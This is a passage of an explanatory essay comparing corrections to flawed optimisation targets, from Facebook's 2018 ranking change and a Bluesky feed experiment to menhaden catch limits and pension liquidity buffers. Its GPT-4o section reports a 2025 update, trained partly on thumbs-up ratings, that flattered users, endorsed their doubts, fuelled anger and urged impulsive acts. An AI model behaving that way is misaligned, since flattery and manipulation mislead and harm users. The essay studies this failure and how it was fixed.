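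An experiment on a few users' feeds can't detect this kind of reaction. The evidence for it is mostly testimony, some of it from people with a grievance. BuzzFeed, whose chief executive complained to Facebook about the divisive posts it rewarded, had lost 13% of its traffic in half a year. But an outside count by the tracking company NewsWhip also found that the change had pushed up articles on divisive topics, according to Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook’s big algorithm change* (2019).

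Facebook's staff proposed several repairs. One was to give less weight to the reactions a post would collect as people shared it. In tests, this reduced false content about civic matters and health, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. But Facebook had come to protect its score for meaningful social interactions (MSI), which it had introduced for its users' benefit, even from changes that might help them. Zuckerberg was reluctant to extend the change. According to a colleague's memo, he said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

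Another repair halved the scores of posts that Facebook's software classified as bad. Nieman Lab (2021) reports that a few posts scored as high as a billion, so they could still reach the top of a feed after their scores were halved. A cap on scores would have prevented this. When Facebook finally gave the angry reaction a weight of zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence.

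Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025), in *Ranking for Engagement*, tried to find out whether the 2018 change affected people's politics. In their mathematical model, a platform ranks news by popularity, and *η* is the extra weight that a share or like adds to a click. If people with extreme views share more readily than moderates, raising *η* moves extreme items up the ranking, where more people click on them. If everyone shares equally readily, raising *η* favors accurate items. This could explain why the same weights work better for holiday photos than for politics.

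They then used Italian surveys from June 2017 to June 2018 to compare people who formed political opinions through the internet with people who did not. After the change, the internet users became 4.6 percentage points more likely to place themselves outside the moderate centre; the average across the whole sample was 36%. Their dislike of other parties' supporters rose by about 0.12 standard deviations according to the paper's table, although the figure in its text is 0.9. The surveys did not include a question about Facebook use. Italy also held an election in March 2018, which may have affected internet users differently. The results hold when Germano and colleagues drop the months before the vote, but that doesn't remove the effects of the vote itself.

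### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a language model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model writes responses during training, several *reward signals* rate them, and the training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

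The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. For example, suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while users rate them 0.5 and 0.9. If the overall reward is a weighted average, the honest answer wins as long as user ratings count for less than a third. Above that, training favors flattery, even though the main signal's scores haven't changed.

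The update had done well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, perhaps because it flattered them. None of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured flattery, even though the company's written rules for its models discourage it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, which it later called the wrong decision.

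User ratings may not be the only cause of the model's flattery. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It did not report testing the model with each change removed in turn. *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, who found it notable that OpenAI had used such ratings as a reward for the first time and considered any use of thumbs-up data risky. OpenAI has since promised to test for flattery before each release and to block a release over a model's behavior even when the measurements look good.

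### A feed that limits extreme users

An experiment on the social network Bluesky had better results. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes how researchers randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. The first ranked posts by predicted engagement, and the second showed the newest posts first. The third also considered engagement, but it moved up constructive posts and moved down posts that were likely to be toxic or came from very frequent posters.

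The engagement feed raised moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports a 57.3% rise in political posts after the election, so the figure of nearly 80% may be for outrage alone.

The redesigned feed showed less toxic and outraged content than the engagement feed. As a reviewer pointed out, this was partly built in, because the researchers had told the software to move toxic posts down. Users of the redesigned feed also did no worse on outcomes the software was not built to protect, which is more informative. They logged in about as often as users of the engagement feed, and after the election they reported enjoying Bluesky more.

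The new feed also showed less constructive content than the engagement feed, although the researchers had designed it to show more. Brady gives two likely reasons in his replies to the journal's reviewers of *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*. About a tenth of the constructive posts also expressed outrage, which the engagement feed promotes. The new feed also moved down very frequent posters, who wrote more toxic posts than other people but also more constructive ones, so penalizing them could cancel the bonus for constructive posts.

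The researchers tested their own design, but they submitted their plan to the journal before the experiment, which made it harder to report only flattering results. With the editor's approval, they lowered the minimum participation from six of the eight weeks to five. They still excluded 359 people for missing surveys and 166 for using Bluesky too little, and Brady reports that other cut-offs gave similar results. Bluesky's users lean left, and eight weeks is too short to see whether frequent posters would avoid the penalty, for example by spreading their posts over several accounts.

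### Leaving menhaden for striped bass

Menhaden are small, oily fish that striped bass and other predators eat along the American Atlantic coast. Since 2020 the Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission (ASMFC) has judged how heavily boats may fish menhaden using *ecological reference points*, which allow as much fishing as possible while leaving enough food for striped bass (ASMFC, 2025). In the Commission's food-web model, striped bass are the predators most sensitive to menhaden fishing, so a catch that is safe for them would probably not make the model's other predators decline.

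The Commission's scientists found in 2025 that menhaden were not overfished, but that boats were catching them faster than the ecological target allowed. Southern Maryland Chronicle's *ASMFC approves modest menhaden cuts stands pat on striped bass* (2025) reports that the new assessment put the weight of the stock 37% lower than before. The Commission's menhaden board cut the 2026 catch limit by 20%, to 186,840 tonnes. According to The Fisherman's *ASMFC Cuts Allowable Bunker Catch 20%*, the Commission estimated that fishing was certain to exceed the ecological target even with this cut, and that only a cut of 50% or more would lower that risk.

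For 2027 the board cut the limit by another 9%, as Harrington (2026) reports in *Interstate fisheries commission approves menhaden quota reduction*, leaving about 170,000 tonnes. *ASMFC Cuts 2027 Menhaden Quota Just 9%* (2026), in the angling magazine On The Water, says that according to the science, the cut should have been 40%, to about 112,000 tonnes, close to half the 2025 limit. The fishing industry had already objected, in a release published by Saving Seafood, that scientists never recommended cuts of 50% or more. Both sides may be right, since scientists can calculate what catch would meet the target without telling the board to adopt it.

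Striped bass are unlikely to recover by 2029, according to the Chronicle. This is weak evidence against the menhaden limits, because people also catch bass, and the limits have allowed more menhaden fishing than the target would. A limit for the whole stock also doesn't account for where the boats fish, as with the penguins off South Africa. In November 2026 the board separately cut the permitted catch in Chesapeake Bay by 34% (Willis 2026, *Atlantic regulators slash Chesapeake Bay menhaden catch by a third*).

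### Liquidity buffers for pension funds

After the gilt crisis of 2022, British regulators set a minimum for the capital LDI funds had to hold against their borrowing. In March 2023 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee recommended that the funds be able to survive a rise in interest rates of at least 2.5 percentage points.

In the earlier example, a pension scheme with £100 put £30 into a fund that held £150 of gilts. A 2.5-point rise in yields would cut the price of those gilts by roughly 40%, or £60. To keep the same hedge, the scheme must now put in £60 instead of £30, which leaves £40 instead of £70 for shares. The buffer makes the scheme bear part of a cost it previously left to others in the gilt market.

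In 2025 interest rates on 30-year gilts reached their highest level since 1998, and the Bank did not need to rescue the funds again. That is encouraging but not a full test, because rates rose much more slowly than in September 2022. The rule also does not cover hedge funds, which also borrow to buy gilts and could be forced to sell them.

### What separates the failures from the partial successes

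| Change | Form | What the addition measured | Who measured the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | weights | comments, reshares and reactions | Facebook's staff, later outsiders |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | weight | users' ratings | OpenAI |
| Bluesky feed, 2024 | weights | frequent posting, toxic and constructive language | the researchers who designed it |
| Menhaden, since 2020 | limit | food left for striped bass | the Commission's scientists |
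| Pension funds, since 2023 | limit | the rise in interest rates a fund can survive | regulators |

The additions differed most clearly in what they measured. Facebook and OpenAI each added another measure of how users react, which could rise along with the harm. The other three additions measured something close to the harm, and each worked against the original target. The feed lost some popular posts, the boats caught fewer fish and the pension schemes held fewer shares. The corrected label for the American health-care algorithm and ranking posts by what users say they want both fit this pattern. But measuring the harm directly is not enough. Amsterdam corrected its welfare model for the bias it wanted to avoid, and the bias still changed direction once the model was in use.

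The evidence is weaker on whether a limit works better than a weight. Both limits did better than the two companies' weights, but public bodies set the limits, which may be why. The Bluesky feed used weights and partly worked. A limit also helps only as far as someone is willing to enforce it, and the menhaden board has twice chosen a catch well above what its ecological target implies.

Facebook's own researchers found the problem within months, and OpenAI's testers sensed one before the release. In both cases, the people who could act on the warning also had a reason to keep the change, because it improved the numbers they were watching. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that whoever revises the target wants utility to rise, but at Facebook that person also wanted the score to rise. Indonesia began to phase out its pesticide subsidies only after its planning agency, which did not run the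 rice programme, had investigated the damage.
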